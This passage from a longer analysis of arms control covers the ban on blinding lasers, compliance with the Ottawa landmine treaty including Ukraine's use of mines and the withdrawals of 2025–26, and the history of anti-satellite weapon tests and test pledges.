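The exemption for optics is the most awkward. A laser can jam an electronic sensor without harming anyone's eyes, but a laser aimed at binoculars passes through them into the eyes of the person holding them. Doswald-Beck argues that nobody could honestly call such blinding incidental. Arkin read the ban as protecting only the naked eye. Governments have never settled whether the ban covers people blinded through optics.

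The Protocol also doesn't ban developing, making or storing the weapons. The Geneva Protocol of 1925 likewise allows parties to keep the weapons it bans. Ten countries wanted to ban production of laser weapons, but four objected that this would require verification, which there was no time to negotiate. India supported a clause on consultations over suspected breaches, but the delegates dropped it, also for lack of time.

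### What became of the lasers

The Protocol entered into force on 30 July 1998. China joined that November and Russia in 1999. The United States did not join until 2009, although Clinton had said the country would follow its terms in the meantime.

Human Rights Watch's *HRW questions US laser programs* (1998) reported that the Pentagon had cancelled several blinding lasers but seemed to be turning others into dazzlers, including the Saber 203, which fits a grenade launcher. American troops later used green dazzlers to stop drivers at checkpoints in Iraq, and in 2009 newspapers reported that they had injured about a dozen of the Army's own soldiers. Some eye specialists had predicted such injuries in the early 1990s, because a beam strong enough to dazzle at long range can permanently damage eyes at close range.

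The fate of the ZM-87 is less certain. Doswald-Beck found signs by 1996 that Norinco had taken it off the market, but later accounts say the company made about 22 and stopped in 2000. Making them was legal even after China joined the ban, though selling them abroad would not have been. In December 2015 the Chinese military's newspaper published photographs of soldiers' "blinding laser weapons", meant to blind targets at short distance or damage night-vision equipment. The report is a reason for suspicion, but the photographs can't establish whether these guns blind permanently or only dazzle.

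### Lasers aimed at aircrews

Since 1995 several governments have accused China, Russia or North Korea of pointing lasers at their aircraft.

| Incident | Suspected source | What the accusers reported | Strength of the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Off Washington State, April 1997 | Russian merchant ship | Eye injuries to a Canadian pilot and an American naval officer in a helicopter | Good for an injury, weak for its source: a limited search found no laser, and a jury rejected the officer's claim |
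| Korean border, 2003 | North Korea, reportedly with a ZM-87 | Laser detected by two American helicopters, no injuries | Rests on American military accounts |
| Djibouti, 2018 | Chinese military base | Minor eye injuries to two American airmen | Formal American protest, but no data published; China denied it |
| West of Guam, February 2020 | Chinese destroyer | Laser invisible to the eye, recorded by an American patrol aircraft's sensor | Fairly strong for a laser, weak for its type |
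| North of Australia, February 2022 | Chinese warship | Laser detected by an Australian patrol aircraft | Fairly strong for a laser, weak for its type; China disputed the account |
| Red Sea, July 2025 | Chinese warship | German surveillance aircraft broke off its mission | Germany summoned the Chinese ambassador but published no data; China denied it |
| North of Scotland, November 2025 | Russian ship Yantar | Lasers directed at British military pilots | Rests on the British defence secretary's statement |

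The evidence is strongest for the incidents over the Pacific in 2020 and 2022, because instruments recorded the beam. But a sensor that detects a laser may not show whether it came from a rangefinder, a dazzler or a banned weapon. American officials also counted more than 20 incidents over the East China Sea by mid-2018, some of which seemed to involve fishing boats. A cheap commercial laser pointer could have caused many of those incidents.

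No accuser has publicly shown that any of these lasers was designed to blind permanently, so none of the cases is an established breach of Protocol IV. North Korea could not have breached it anyway, because it has never joined the CCW. A prediction that China and Russia would go on harassing aircraft with lasers would have decent support, but the treaty mostly does not cover that behaviour.

### Why armies held back

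The simplest explanation is that the weapon did not work well. By 1995 the United States had spent, by some estimates, more than $400 million on such lasers over two decades without fully fielding one. The operator could not easily tell whether he had hit anything, and smoke or dust weakened the beam. To blind a sniper, the laser had to line up almost exactly with his scope. A Pentagon spokesman said that the LCMS had little real value and that a soldier carrying its heavy pack could carry nothing else, according to The Spokesman-Review's *Laser-Gun That Blinds Ruled Out*. Grant wrote that it would be hard to design any portable laser that permanently blinded people in realistic battle conditions.

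Both statements deserve some skepticism, because the spokesman was defending a cancellation and Grant was defending other lasers against the charge that they were dangerous. The Army's lawyers had thought the LCMS could blind people, and Army officers had just ordered fifty of the weapons.

Governments also had better alternatives to blinding lasers, and could accept the ban while giving up almost nothing they were already using. Guided weapons had a longer range and could destroy a tank, whereas a laser would only have jammed its sights. Armies most valued the laser rangefinders and designators that made other weapons accurate, and the Protocol still allowed these.

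There is also some evidence for the norm. In early 1995, before any ban existed, American commanders in Somalia did not let Marines use the available Saber 203 to dazzle people, and officials reportedly cited "humane reasons". A source in Military & Aerospace Electronics' *Optical warfare* blamed public stigma for the end of the LCMS. Armies also own many rangefinders that can damage eyes, but none is known to have made a practice of using them against enemy soldiers' eyes since 1995. American military intelligence thought that lasers had probably injured soldiers' eyes in the Iran-Iraq war of the 1980s, and that troops had possibly used them to blind the enemy on purpose. The poor performance of special blinding guns does not explain the later restraint, because soldiers already have the rangefinders. But armies may have had little reason to blind enemies this way, since a soldier who has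 an enemy in his rangefinder can usually have him shot.

The weapon's low value probably made the ban possible, and the stigma then helped end programmes that some officers still wanted. The argument that adversaries would cheat played little part. If one had cheated, the United States could have fought back with all its other weapons, so L in the earlier formula was close to zero.

That makes Protocol IV weak evidence about a weapon that armies badly want. Scharre and Lamberth consider military value the most important influence on whether states want arms control. Generals would fight harder to keep a valuable weapon, and cheating with it would do the other side more harm. Governments would probably insist on verification, which the delegates in Vienna did without. The same conference was also supposed to tighten the rules on antipersonnel mines, which armies had laid by the million, but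 it deadlocked over them.

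## Antipersonnel mines and the treaty the major powers stayed out of

The CCW conference that banned blinding lasers in October 1995 met again the next spring and tightened its rules on antipersonnel mines, which explode when a person steps on them, touches them or comes near. Armies now had to fence and watch their long-lived mines, and most other mines had to self-destruct within a set time. Armies could still lay as many mines as they liked. The CCW made decisions by consensus, so the governments that relied most on mines could block stronger rules.

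In October 1996 Lloyd Axworthy, Canada's foreign minister, brought 50 countries to Ottawa to discuss a complete ban. He ended the meeting by inviting governments to come back in fourteen months and sign one, as Global Rift's *The Ottawa Treaty at 29* (2026) recounts. Small and middle-sized countries led the drafting, and worked closely with the ICRC and the International Campaign to Ban Landmines (ICBL), a coalition of non-governmental groups. At the final talks in Oslo in September 1997, a two-thirds majority could settle disputed points, so no country had a veto. (Some supporters of a treaty on autonomous weapons want to leave the CCW in the same way.)

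That December, 122 countries signed the Mine Ban Treaty, and it entered into force in March 1999. The United States, Russia, China, India, Pakistan and both Koreas did not sign and have not joined since. The organisers had expected most of them to stay out. Whether the ban was worth having depends on what it achieved without these countries.

A party promises "never under any circumstances" to use, make, acquire, keep or transfer antipersonnel mines. Each country has four years after joining to destroy its stockpile and ten to clear the minefields on its territory, though it can ask for more time to clear them. The treaty does not allow reservations. Mines that a soldier sets off by remote control remain legal, as do mines against vehicles. Parties report on themselves every year and can ask one another for explanations, but there is no inspectorate like the OPCW. A party can withdraw with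 six months' notice, but if it is at war when the six months end, it stays bound until the war is over.

### The American refusal

In 1994, President Clinton called for the eventual elimination of antipersonnel mines. In January 1997, his administration chose to seek a ban at the Conference on Disarmament in Geneva, because Russia, China and other large producers belonged to that body and would not join the Ottawa process. Critics of the Ottawa process said that a treaty without those countries would take mines away from armies that were not causing the problem.

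They were right about who would stay out, but the alternative, the Conference on Disarmament, also works by consensus and never began negotiating a mine ban. States did not have the option of a treaty that both banned mines and included Russia and China.

American delegates joined the Oslo talks late and asked for an exception for Korea, a delay of up to nine years, and permission to keep the antipersonnel mines that American forces scatter among anti-tank mines to stop the enemy from clearing them by hand. The other governments would not accept exceptions. On 17 September 1997 Clinton announced that he would not sign, saying that the safety of American troops was "a line that I simply cannot cross".

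About 37,000 of those troops were in South Korea, facing a North Korean army of roughly a million. Seoul is only about 50 kilometres from the border, and American commanders counted on mines to slow an attack until reinforcements arrived. That July the Joint Chiefs of Staff and the regional commanders, sixteen four-star officers in all, had written to Congress opposing a bill to end American use of the mines.

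Some retired officers disagreed. Fifteen of them had published a letter in 1996 supporting a ban. They included Norman Schwarzkopf, who had led the coalition forces in the 1991 Gulf War, and James Hollingsworth, who had commanded the troops guarding the main invasion route to Seoul. Hollingsworth thought that if South Korea's defence depended on these mines, it was in serious trouble.

The Korea argument, the most influential objection to the treaty, was about the military value of mines, which the ICRC had tried to assess the year before. It did not depend on whether North Korea would keep a ban. The mines were there to stop soldiers, and North Korea would still have had a million soldiers even if it had joined the treaty and obeyed it perfectly.

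### The Red Cross study

The ICRC was already campaigning for a ban when it published *Anti-personnel Landmines: Friend or Foe?* in March 1996. Patrick Blagden, a retired British brigadier and combat engineer who had advised the United Nations on mine clearance, wrote the study. He used military histories and officers' experience to examine 26 conflicts from 1940 onwards, including insurgencies and wars between states. A panel of military experts from several countries reviewed his draft and endorsed its conclusions.

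Blagden found no war in which antipersonnel mines had played a major part in the outcome. Attackers willing to take casualties crossed minefields or blasted a way through them. A minefield was useful only if troops watched it and could fire on anyone trying to clear it, which made long border minefields expensive. Armies under pressure also lost track of where they had laid their mines, and then took casualties from them. He concluded that the mines had some tactical value under demanding conditions, but that the harm to civilians far outweighed it.

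Deciding a war is a very hard test for any small weapon, and even rifles might fail it. A commander defending a hill is more likely to ask whether mines will delay an attack by an hour. The study had little precise evidence on this, because armies had kept few records of what their mines did. American forces scattered about 118,000 mines, most of them anti-tank, in the 1991 Gulf War. When congressional auditors reviewed the war, the Pentagon also could not produce evidence that the mines had killed any Iraqis or restricted their movement.

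The study supports the modest claim that most armies could give up the weapon and lose little. Their behavior would be poor evidence of what a country does when it faces invasion.

### Inside and outside the treaty

Landmine Monitor, an annual report from the ICBL, is the fullest record of what followed. The ICBL wants every country to join the treaty, but Landmine Monitor names offenders among the parties as readily as among countries outside it. The figures below come mainly from Landmine Monitor (2025).

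| | Parties | Countries outside |
|---|---|---|
| Stockpiles | 94 have destroyed more than 55 million mines; Ukraine and Greece still held 3.6 million, years past their deadlines | Down from an estimated 160 million in 1999 to perhaps under 50 million |
| Production | 36 former producers joined; evidence of new production in Ukraine | Egypt, Israel, Nepal and the United States had stopped; 12 remained on the list of producers |
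| Trade | Ukraine received American mines in 2024 | No transfer between states conclusively documented from 1999 until the American one |
| Recent use by governments | Ukraine; allegations against Cambodia, which denies them | Russia, Myanmar, Iran, North Korea |

The destruction of 55 million mines is the treaty's most solid result. Parties have also cleared a lot of land, though slowly. According to Global Rift, 32 parties have cleared every known minefield on their territory, most recently Croatia in March 2026. Clearance teams destroyed 115,000 antipersonnel mines in 2025, according to *2026 Clearing the Mines report out now* (2026), a notice from the British mine-clearance charity MAG.

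The fall in stockpiles outside the treaty is much less certain than it looks. Landmine Monitor used to estimate that China had 110 million mines. In 2014 China told Landmine Monitor that it had fewer than five million, but did not make clear how it had counted them. That revision accounts for nearly all of the apparent decline. China may have destroyed tens of millions of mines, or may never have had that many.

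The evidence on trade is better. At least nine countries outside the treaty, including Russia, China, India and Pakistan, adopted formal moratoria on exports. There were lapses: deminers in Afghanistan found Iranian mines stamped with the years 1999 and 2000, after Iran said it had stopped exporting them. But the open trade in mines, once common, nearly disappeared. Production also shrank. More than 50 countries once produced mines, but only 12 are still listed as producers, and of those only India, Myanmar, Russia and South Korea appeared to be actively making or developing them in 2025.

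Stigma probably explains some of this, as Axworthy's supporters had hoped. Every year the UN General Assembly votes on a resolution urging all countries to join the treaty. Many countries outside the treaty vote for it, and until 2023 no country voted against it. But exporting cheap mines was never very profitable, so governments gave up little by ending exports. Stigma did less to restrain governments that thought they needed the weapon. Russia laid mines in Chechnya, and India and Pakistan laid them along their border during the crisis of 2001–02, in one of the largest minelaying operations in decades.

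### Use and casualties by year

| Year | Recorded casualties | Outsiders found using the mines | Parties reported to have used them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1999 | About 9,000 | Around ten or more | None confirmed |
| 2013 | 3,456 | Myanmar, Syria | None confirmed |
| 2020 | 7,093 | Myanmar | None confirmed |
| 2021 | 5,544 | Myanmar | None confirmed |
| 2022 | 4,709 | Myanmar, Russia | Ukraine |
| 2023 | 5,757 | Myanmar, Russia | Unclear |
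| 2024 | 6,279 | Myanmar, Russia, Iran, North Korea | Ukraine |
| 2025 | 6,929 | Myanmar, Russia, Iran, North Korea | Ukraine; Cambodia, according to Thailand |

According to Landmine Monitor (2021), the annual total was lowest in 2013. UN News' *Landmine casualties 'exceptionally high', Syria and Afghanistan worst-hit* (2021) reports that by 2021, Myanmar's was the only government that researchers could confirm was still laying the mines. Before then, the main breach by a party to the treaty was in Yemen, whose government admitted that its Republican Guard had laid mines in 2011. So almost every government that promised not to use the mines kept its promise for more than twenty years.

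The casualty column does not follow the same pattern, since it measures much more than treaty violations. It counts people killed or injured when a person or vehicle sets off a mine of any kind or another explosive left over from fighting, such as an unexploded shell or cluster bomblet. It excludes people hit by the original attack, such as the air strikes and artillery fire that made up a third of the incidents in a UN data set for north-eastern Nigeria. The researchers gather reports from hospitals, national mine-action centres, aid agencies and the press, and Landmine and Cluster Munition Monitor's *Preliminary Global Casualty Data for 2025* (2026) describes the results as a minimum.

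Of the 6,279 casualties in 2024, factory-made antipersonnel mines caused 1,540, and improvised mines, which armed groups usually make, caused 2,077. Leftover shells and similar explosives caused most of the rest. Casualties were also high in 2020, even though Myanmar was the only government laying mines, because improvised devices alone killed or injured 2,126 people.

Landmine Monitor 2026 counts at least 6,929 casualties in 2025, 10 per cent more than in 2024, and 84 per cent of the casualties were civilians, according to MAG's *2026 Landmine Monitor out now* (2026). Half were in Myanmar and Syria, which are both outside the treaty. Myanmar had 1,891, and Syria had 1,602, an increase of more than 50 per cent (ABC News' *Global land mine casualties hit a 5-year high* (2026)).

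The two countries' totals have different causes. In Myanmar, where the army seized power in 2021, both the army and its opponents are laying new mines. BNI's *Myanmar records world’s highest landmine casualties as conflict intensifies, says Landmine Monitor* reports 545 casualties there in 2022 and 2,029 in 2024. In Syria, people are returning to homes and fields that the warring sides mined years ago. Most of the other countries with more than 100 casualties in the preliminary data, such as Afghanistan and Nigeria, are parties to the treaty. Their governments keep the ban, but armed groups on their territory break it, and old mines remain in the ground.

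Casualties from factory-made antipersonnel mines, a better indicator of what armies have been doing, rose from 439 in 2020 to 1,540 in 2024. Some of those mines were old, but the increase is consistent with armies laying mines again.

### American policy since 1997

The United States has changed its position with almost every president.

| Year | Decision |
|---|---|
| 1992 | Congress suspends exports of antipersonnel mines |
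| 1998 | Clinton says the country will join by 2006 if it finds suitable alternatives |
| 2004 | Bush drops that aim, keeps self-destructing mines and promises to give up long-lived ones after 2010, even in Korea |
| 2014 | Obama ends production and limits use to Korea |
| 2020 | Trump allows commanders to use self-destructing mines anywhere |
| 2022 | Biden restores the limit to Korea |
| 2024 | Biden sends antipersonnel mines to Ukraine |
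| 2025 | Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth reportedly rescinds Biden's limits and orders a new policy |

American practice changed much less than policy. For three decades after the Gulf War, American forces used hardly any antipersonnel mines, and the United States became one of the largest funders of mine clearance. By 2014 it was following most of the treaty's terms outside Korea. But it had made no binding promise, so each new president could reverse the policy without breaking the treaty or giving the six months' notice required to withdraw from it.

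The 2024 transfer contradicted Biden's own 2022 policy, under which the United States would not help anyone outside Korea do what the treaty forbids. It was also the first transfer between states that Landmine Monitor had conclusively documented, and the recipient was a party to the treaty.

### Mines in Ukraine

Russia has used at least 13 types of antipersonnel mine since it invaded Ukraine in February 2022. It has laid them by hand, fired them in rockets and dropped them from drones, including over residential districts of Kherson. Landmine Monitor describes this as the most widespread use in decades. Mines and unexploded ordnance may contaminate almost a quarter of the country, according to Ukrainian estimates.

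The war is also the best test of Blagden's conclusions since he wrote them. In the summer of 2023, deep Russian minefields did much to stop Ukraine's counter-offensive in the south. Most of the armoured vehicles lost there were hit by anti-tank mines, which the treaty allows, or by artillery, missiles and drones. But antipersonnel mines made it far more dangerous for engineers to clear a path on foot. Blagden had said that mines work when troops watch them and cover them with fire, and cheap drones have made both easier. His finding that antipersonnel mines had only marginal military value now looks too broad to apply to a long, static front.

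Ukraine also began using mines early in the war. Human Rights Watch found that Ukrainian rockets had scattered small "petal" mines around the Russian-held city of Izium in 2022, causing at least 11 civilian casualties. Ukraine promised to investigate. By June 2026 it had not reported any findings, according to Human Rights Watch's *Statement on Compliance to the Mine Ban Treaty Intersessional Meeting* (2026).

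Ukraine's use of antipersonnel mines has since become less well hidden. Ukrainian units have posted videos of drones dropping the mines, soldiers have shown off the American artillery shells that carry them, and volunteers have raised money online to make 10,000 mine casings with 3D printers. Meanwhile, in its official report to the other parties in April 2025, Ukraine stated in capital letters that it did not produce antipersonnel mines. The scale of Ukrainian use is unknown, and many of the videos do not show where they were filmed, but the evidence that Ukraine has broken the treaty is strong.

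On 18 July 2025 Ukraine notified the United Nations that it had suspended the treaty's operation until the end of the war. Its foreign ministry argued that Russia's mass use of mines gave "an asymmetric advantage for the aggressor". Ukraine based its legal case on Article 62 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, which lets a state leave or suspend a treaty after a fundamental change of circumstances that nobody foresaw. It said it had joined the treaty relying on the Budapest Memorandum of 1994, in which Russia, Britain and the United States promised not to use force against it.

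Landmine Monitor and Human Rights Watch reject this reasoning. The treaty applies "under any circumstances" and delays withdrawal for a country at war, so its drafters plainly foresaw war and left no room for a party to drop its obligations when fighting starts. This is a strong objection. Landmine Monitor also argues that Article 73 of the Vienna Convention rules out Article 62 during armed conflict. That argument is weaker, because Article 73 provides only that the convention does not prejudge how the outbreak of hostilities affects treaties. The other parties have since reaffirmed that Ukraine remains bound.

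### Five withdrawals

On 18 March 2025 the defence ministers of Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland jointly recommended leaving the treaty. They wrote that security in their region had "fundamentally deteriorated" and that their forces needed "flexibility and freedom of choice". Finland followed two weeks later. Its prime minister said the country faced no immediate military threat but wanted to prepare in more ways. President Alexander Stubb stressed that Finland's neighbour Russia had never joined the treaty and used mines ruthlessly.

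Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania left the treaty on 27 December 2025, Finland on 10 January 2026 and Poland on 20 February. No party had left before. Finland, Lithuania and Poland have said they will make antipersonnel mines again. All five gave notice and remained bound until their withdrawals took effect, so they did not break the treaty.

Some of their own generals had advised against leaving the treaty. In January 2024 the commander of Latvia's armed forces, Leonīds Kalniņš, said that "far more efficient and modern weapon systems than landmines" could do the same work. He added that mines do little against mechanised units and that guarding minefields around the clock would take many people. Estonia's commander, Andrus Merilo, told a parliamentary committee in December 2024 that his forces did not need Estonia to leave the treaty to defend the country. The Finnish Defence Forces had said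 in 2022 that the mines were not a critical capability.

The ministers may have been signalling to Moscow and their own voters as much as filling a military gap. But military opinion was not unanimous, and it was changing. By late 2024 Finland's new chief of defence, Janne Jaakkola, wanted to reopen the question of antipersonnel mines because Russia was attacking in Ukraine with large numbers of infantry, which such mines are meant to stop.

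### What gave way

The opening formula, which compared the gain from mutual restraint with the loss from being cheated, does not fit this treaty well. Russia was never going to give up mines, so p, the chance that the adversary has the weapon anyway, was always 1. By the formula, no neighbour of Russia should have joined. They joined because much of the benefit of giving up mines does not depend on what other countries do. A country that lays no mines will not cripple its own farmers or spend decades clearing its fields.

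If that benefit is H and p is 1, joining makes sense as long as H is greater than L, which depends on how likely an invasion is. In an invented example, H is 2 and the loss from going without mines in an invasion is 20. If the chance of invasion is 2 per cent, L is 0.4 and joining makes sense, but at 15 per cent L is 3 and it does not. A government could therefore sensibly join in 2012, as Finland did, and leave in 2025 without any change in Russia's policy on mines. If Kalniņš was right that other weapons work as well as mines, the loss is much less than 20 and the withdrawals were a mistake.

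Russia's invasion of Ukraine ended the ban for Russia's neighbours, but Russia did not cheat, because it had never joined the treaty. The ban had worked for a quarter of a century without it. The only clear breach was by Ukraine, while it was under attack. Even if Russia had laid no mines in that war, the Baltic governments would still have had its infantry to worry about.

So far, the damage to the treaty has been limited to countries that border Russia, namely Ukraine and the five that left. Norway, a NATO member that also borders Russia, has stayed in. The treaty has 162 parties, including recent members the Marshall Islands and Tonga, and Lebanon, which joined in 2026.

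Since July 2025 Thailand has said that Cambodian troops secretly laid new mines along the two countries' border, maiming Thai soldiers on patrol. Four days of fighting between the two countries followed one of the explosions. Cambodia says the mines are left over from its old wars, but a British mine expert who studied photographs of them judged that they had been in the ground for no more than a few months. If Thailand is right, Cambodia secretly violated a treaty it had joined, despite having suffered more from mines than almost any other country and having hosted the treaty's review conference in 2024.

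Sceptics can fairly say that a ban fails when it matters most if countries abandon it under threat of invasion. The treaty did little to protect civilians in Kherson. Finland and Poland, which complied, each destroyed about a million mines and now have to pay for new ones. But mines are cheap to replace, and both countries had time to start before anyone attacked them. Ukraine had less choice, having destroyed about half of its Soviet-era stock before it went to war, though it still had more than three million petal mines that it should have destroyed by 2010.

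## Tests of anti-satellite weapons

No treaty bans countries from building anti-satellite weapons or from using them to destroy their own satellites. The United States and the Soviet Union discussed limits on these weapons in the late 1970s. In 1984 the Reagan administration told Congress that it had found no further agreement worth having, partly because compliance would be hard to verify. The two countries never signed a treaty, so nobody can know whether the Soviet Union would have complied. But both stopped destroying satellites for long periods without a treaty, and many governments have since promised not to destroy satellites in tests.

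### How to attack a satellite

A satellite in low Earth orbit, which extends up to an altitude of about 2,000 kilometres, moves at more than seven kilometres a second. A direct-ascent weapon is a missile launched from the ground, a ship or an aircraft that climbs straight to the satellite and rams it. The missile needs no explosive at such speeds. A co-orbital weapon enters orbit first and then manoeuvres close to its target. The main Soviet co-orbital weapon weighed 1,400 kilograms. According to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *A History of Anti-Satellite Programs* (2012), its operators had to wait an average of six hours for the target's orbit to pass over the launch site. The weapon then took up to three hours to get within tens of metres of the target, where it exploded.

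Other attacks leave the satellite in one piece. A jammer drowns out its radio signals, and a laser can dazzle its camera or, at higher power, damage it. A nuclear explosion, the least discriminating method, would destroy every satellite nearby, and its radiation would damage many more over the following weeks.

A ban on destructive tests would be fairly easy to verify, because such tests are nearly impossible to hide. Radars routinely track objects in low orbit down to about ten centimetres across, and analysts can trace a cloud of fragments back to the moment when the satellite broke up. A ban on possessing the weapons would be very hard to verify, because a weapon that nobody has fired is hard to distinguish from equipment with other uses. Interceptors built to stop ballistic missiles can often hit satellites too, which are easier targets because they follow predictable paths. Similarly,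 a spacecraft that can approach a satellite to repair it can also ram it.

### The talks of 1978–79

The United States ran the first anti-satellite (ASAT) test in 1959, when a missile launched from a bomber passed within 20 miles of an American satellite. In the 1960s it kept nuclear-armed interceptors on two Pacific islands. *ASAT Arms Control*, a 1985 history by the congressional Office of Technology Assessment, says Washington did not think the first Soviet tests, which ended in 1971, required a response. Washington became concerned when Moscow resumed testing in 1976. In March 1977, President Carter announced that he had suggested to the Soviets that both countries give up the chance to destroy observation satellites. The Pentagon said the same month that it was speeding up its military space programmes.

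Delegations met in Helsinki in June 1978, in Bern in early 1979 and in Vienna from April to June that year. They discussed limits on attacking satellites and on developing anti-satellite weapons, but had trouble agreeing on what counted as an anti-satellite weapon. The Soviet Union objected to the American Space Shuttle, then under development, because it could pull a satellite into its cargo bay.

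The two countries were also at different stages, with the Soviet weapon in service and the Americans still designing a better one that they had not yet tested. A short moratorium would have stopped Soviet tests while American engineers caught up on the ground, but a permanent one might have left the United States behind. After Vienna both delegations went home to consult. Then the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan, the United States did not ratify the SALT II treaty on nuclear missiles, and the talks never resumed. They failed mainly for reasons that had little to do with a fear of cheating.

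Reason's *Andropov's Orbiting Bombs*, a sceptical account from the 1980s, says that Moscow did not respond to Carter's 1978 offer of a moratorium and kept testing. But the Secure World Foundation's *Russian Co-orbital Anti-Satellite Testing* (2024) lists no tests between 19 May 1978, three weeks before the Helsinki meeting, and 18 April 1980, when the talks were over. The Soviets may have been holding back while there was something to negotiate. The gap may also be a coincidence, since by then they were testing only about once a year.

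### The case against a ban in 1984

In August 1983 the Soviet leader, Yuri Andropov, told visiting American senators that his country was ready to eliminate its existing anti-satellite systems and ban new ones. He also announced a moratorium under which the Soviet Union would not launch such weapons as long as other countries did not station them in space.

Soviet diplomats then gave the United Nations a draft treaty that would have banned all ASAT tests and required countries to destroy their existing ASAT weapons. It would also have banned the military use of manned spacecraft, which the United States was unlikely to accept because the Shuttle carried military satellites. Reagan had announced a missile defence programme, much of it meant for space, five months earlier, and Andropov was probably trying partly to slow it.

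Congress asked for a report on the administration's policy and received it on 31 March 1984. In the covering letter, published by The White House (1984), Reagan said the government had found no new agreement that would, on balance, benefit the United States and its allies. The first difficulty he listed was verification.

The administration had explained the difficulty more fully that February in the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency's *ACDA Draft Report on H.J. Res. 87* (1984), a draft letter to the House. The Soviet interceptor was fairly small and flew on a rocket that also launched ordinary satellites. The United States did not know how many interceptors existed, so Moscow could easily hide some for a crisis. Even if Moscow destroyed them all, it could keep the technology and rebuild quickly, while new protection for American satellites would take years. Because the United States relied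 on a small number of satellites, even small-scale cheating could do disproportionate harm.

This is one of the better versions of the non-compliance argument because the agency explained why L, the loss from being cheated, would be high as well as why the cheating might go unnoticed. Its case was strong against a ban on possession but much weaker against a ban on destructive tests, which would not have required counting interceptors in warehouses. Writing for the Federation of American Scientists, Pike (1983) urged the two countries to resume negotiations soon because he thought the chance to avert an arms race in space would gradually disappear over the next two years, while the Americans tested their new weapon.

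The administration also objected to an ASAT ban for a reason that did not depend on Soviet cheating. Soviet satellites tracked American warships and could direct missiles at them, and the Pentagon wanted to be able to shoot those satellites down. A ban would have made them safer even if Moscow had complied perfectly. In 1926, Senator Reed had similarly wanted the United States to keep the option of using gas.

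### One American test

Many members of Congress wanted to try negotiation. For the 1985 budget year, Congress allowed at most three tests against objects in space, and only after the president certified that he was seeking an agreement in good faith. The House had voted for a stricter rule, barring American tests unless the Soviet Union or another foreign power tested first. James Hackett, in *Violating SALT*, a paper for the Heritage Foundation, objected that this would leave the United States with an untested weapon and reward a government that was already jamming American satellites.

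On 13 September 1985 an F-15 fighter launched a missile at Solwind, an ageing American research satellite, and destroyed it at an altitude of 555 kilometres. Radars tracked more than 250 pieces. The last piece fell out of orbit in 2002, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists.

Congress banned further tests against satellites that December, a day after the Air Force had put two targets into orbit for the next tests. It renewed the ban in 1986 and 1987, the second time with a clause that would lift it if the Soviet Union resumed testing. The ban lapsed in 1988, but by then the Air Force had abandoned the weapon. Congress also refused $100 million for a replacement.

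### Did Moscow keep its moratorium?

The Soviet Union last launched an interceptor at a satellite on 18 June 1982, more than a year before Andropov's announcement. It did not do so again before it dissolved in 1991, even after the United States destroyed Solwind. The Reagan administration agreed that the Soviets were keeping the moratorium. The White House's *The U.S. Anti-Satellite (ASAT) Program* (1987), which urged Congress to lift its testing ban, expected Moscow to refrain from testing as long as this kept the United States from testing too. It added that the Soviets could stop only because they already had "a proven and deployed ASAT".

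The Secure World Foundation lists nine anti-satellite interceptors that the Soviets launched at targets from 1977 onwards and counts six of them as failures. A weapon that failed this often needed more tests, so the Soviets gave up a chance to improve it when they stopped testing.

Soviet research continued in secret. In 1987 the Soviets tried to launch an unarmed prototype of a battle station for use against American missile defences, but it fell into the Pacific. Mikhail Gorbachev had learned of the project only shortly before the launch, and he refused to pay for more. Engineers also developed a new ASAT system called Naryad and flew its rocket twice without a target, in November 1990 and December 1991. None of this work clearly broke Andropov's promise, which covered launching weapons, but it fits the American warning that a country could observe a limit on tests while preparing the next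 weapon.

Some American fears about hidden Soviet work proved exaggerated. The 1987 report said that two high-powered lasers at Sary Shagan in Kazakhstan might be able to damage satellites. The Soviet Academy of Sciences and the Natural Resources Defense Council, a private American group, arranged for an American delegation to visit in July 1989. The visitors found low-powered lasers that had trouble even tracking a satellite.

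After Solwind, no country destroyed a satellite in a test for more than 21 years. China ended the pause in January 2007.

### The tests since 1985

| Date | Country | Target | Altitude | Pieces tracked | Still in orbit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| September 1985 | United States | Solwind, a research satellite | 555 km | More than 250 | None |
| January 2007 | China | Fengyun-1C, an old weather satellite | About 865 km | About 3,500 | Most |
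| February 2008 | United States | USA-193, a failed spy satellite | About 240 km | About 175 | None |
| March 2019 | India | Microsat-R, launched as a target | About 280 km | About 130 | None |
| November 2021 | Russia | Cosmos 1408, a defunct spy satellite | About 480 km | More than 1,800 | Few |

Altitude is the most important factor in the table. At 250 kilometres, there is enough air to drag most fragments down within weeks or months, though a collision throws some much higher. At 865 kilometres, fragments can stay in orbit for decades.

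China said nothing about its test for almost two weeks. The United States described its 2008 shot at the satellite USA-193 as a safety measure, because the satellite was about to fall to Earth with a tank of toxic fuel. The Navy used a missile-defence interceptor with modified software. Other governments could reasonably conclude that every ship carrying those interceptors could threaten satellites, and no treaty inspector could have told the missile-defence version from the anti-satellite version from the outside.

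The Russian test forced the seven people aboard the International Space Station, two of them Russian cosmonauts, to shelter in their docked spacecraft. U.S. Space Command's *Russian Direct-Ascent Anti-Satellite Missile Test Creates Significant, Long-Lasting Space Debris* (2021) reported more than 1,500 trackable pieces of debris on the day of the test and predicted hundreds of thousands of smaller ones. Russia denied that the debris was dangerous.

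By the end of February 2026, trackers had catalogued 6,904 pieces of debris from all four countries' tests since the 1960s, and 2,773 of them were still in orbit, according to the Secure World Foundation's *2026 Global Counterspace Capabilities Report* (2026). China's single test produced about half of the total.

### The pledge of April 2022

Five months after the Russian test, Vice President Kamala Harris announced that the United States would not conduct destructive tests of direct-ascent ASAT missiles. The pledge has no legal force, and it did not limit possession of such missiles, weapons already in orbit, or tests against empty points in space. The United States gave up little, because Air Force officials had disliked such weapons for years over the danger their debris would pose to American satellites, and the 2008 shot had already shown that the country could hit a satellite.

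In December 2022 the UN General Assembly passed an American-led resolution urging other countries to make the same commitment. The vote was 155 to 9, with Russia and China opposed and India among the 9 abstentions. The Stimson Center's *Shifting Out of Neutral* counts 34 countries that had joined the United States in the pledge by 2023, including every member of the European Union. Norway and Costa Rica joined by the end of that year, bringing the total to 37 with the United States. None of the other 36 had ever destroyed a satellite, and few had the means to.

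Sceptics in Washington doubted that Russia or China would follow the American example, and neither has. Both governments say they want a treaty instead. Their draft, first presented in 2008, would ban placing weapons in space but still let countries develop missiles that attack satellites from the ground. The United States has rejected it, partly because nobody could verify it. Russia and China complain that the American pledge restricts a kind of test the United States no longer needs.

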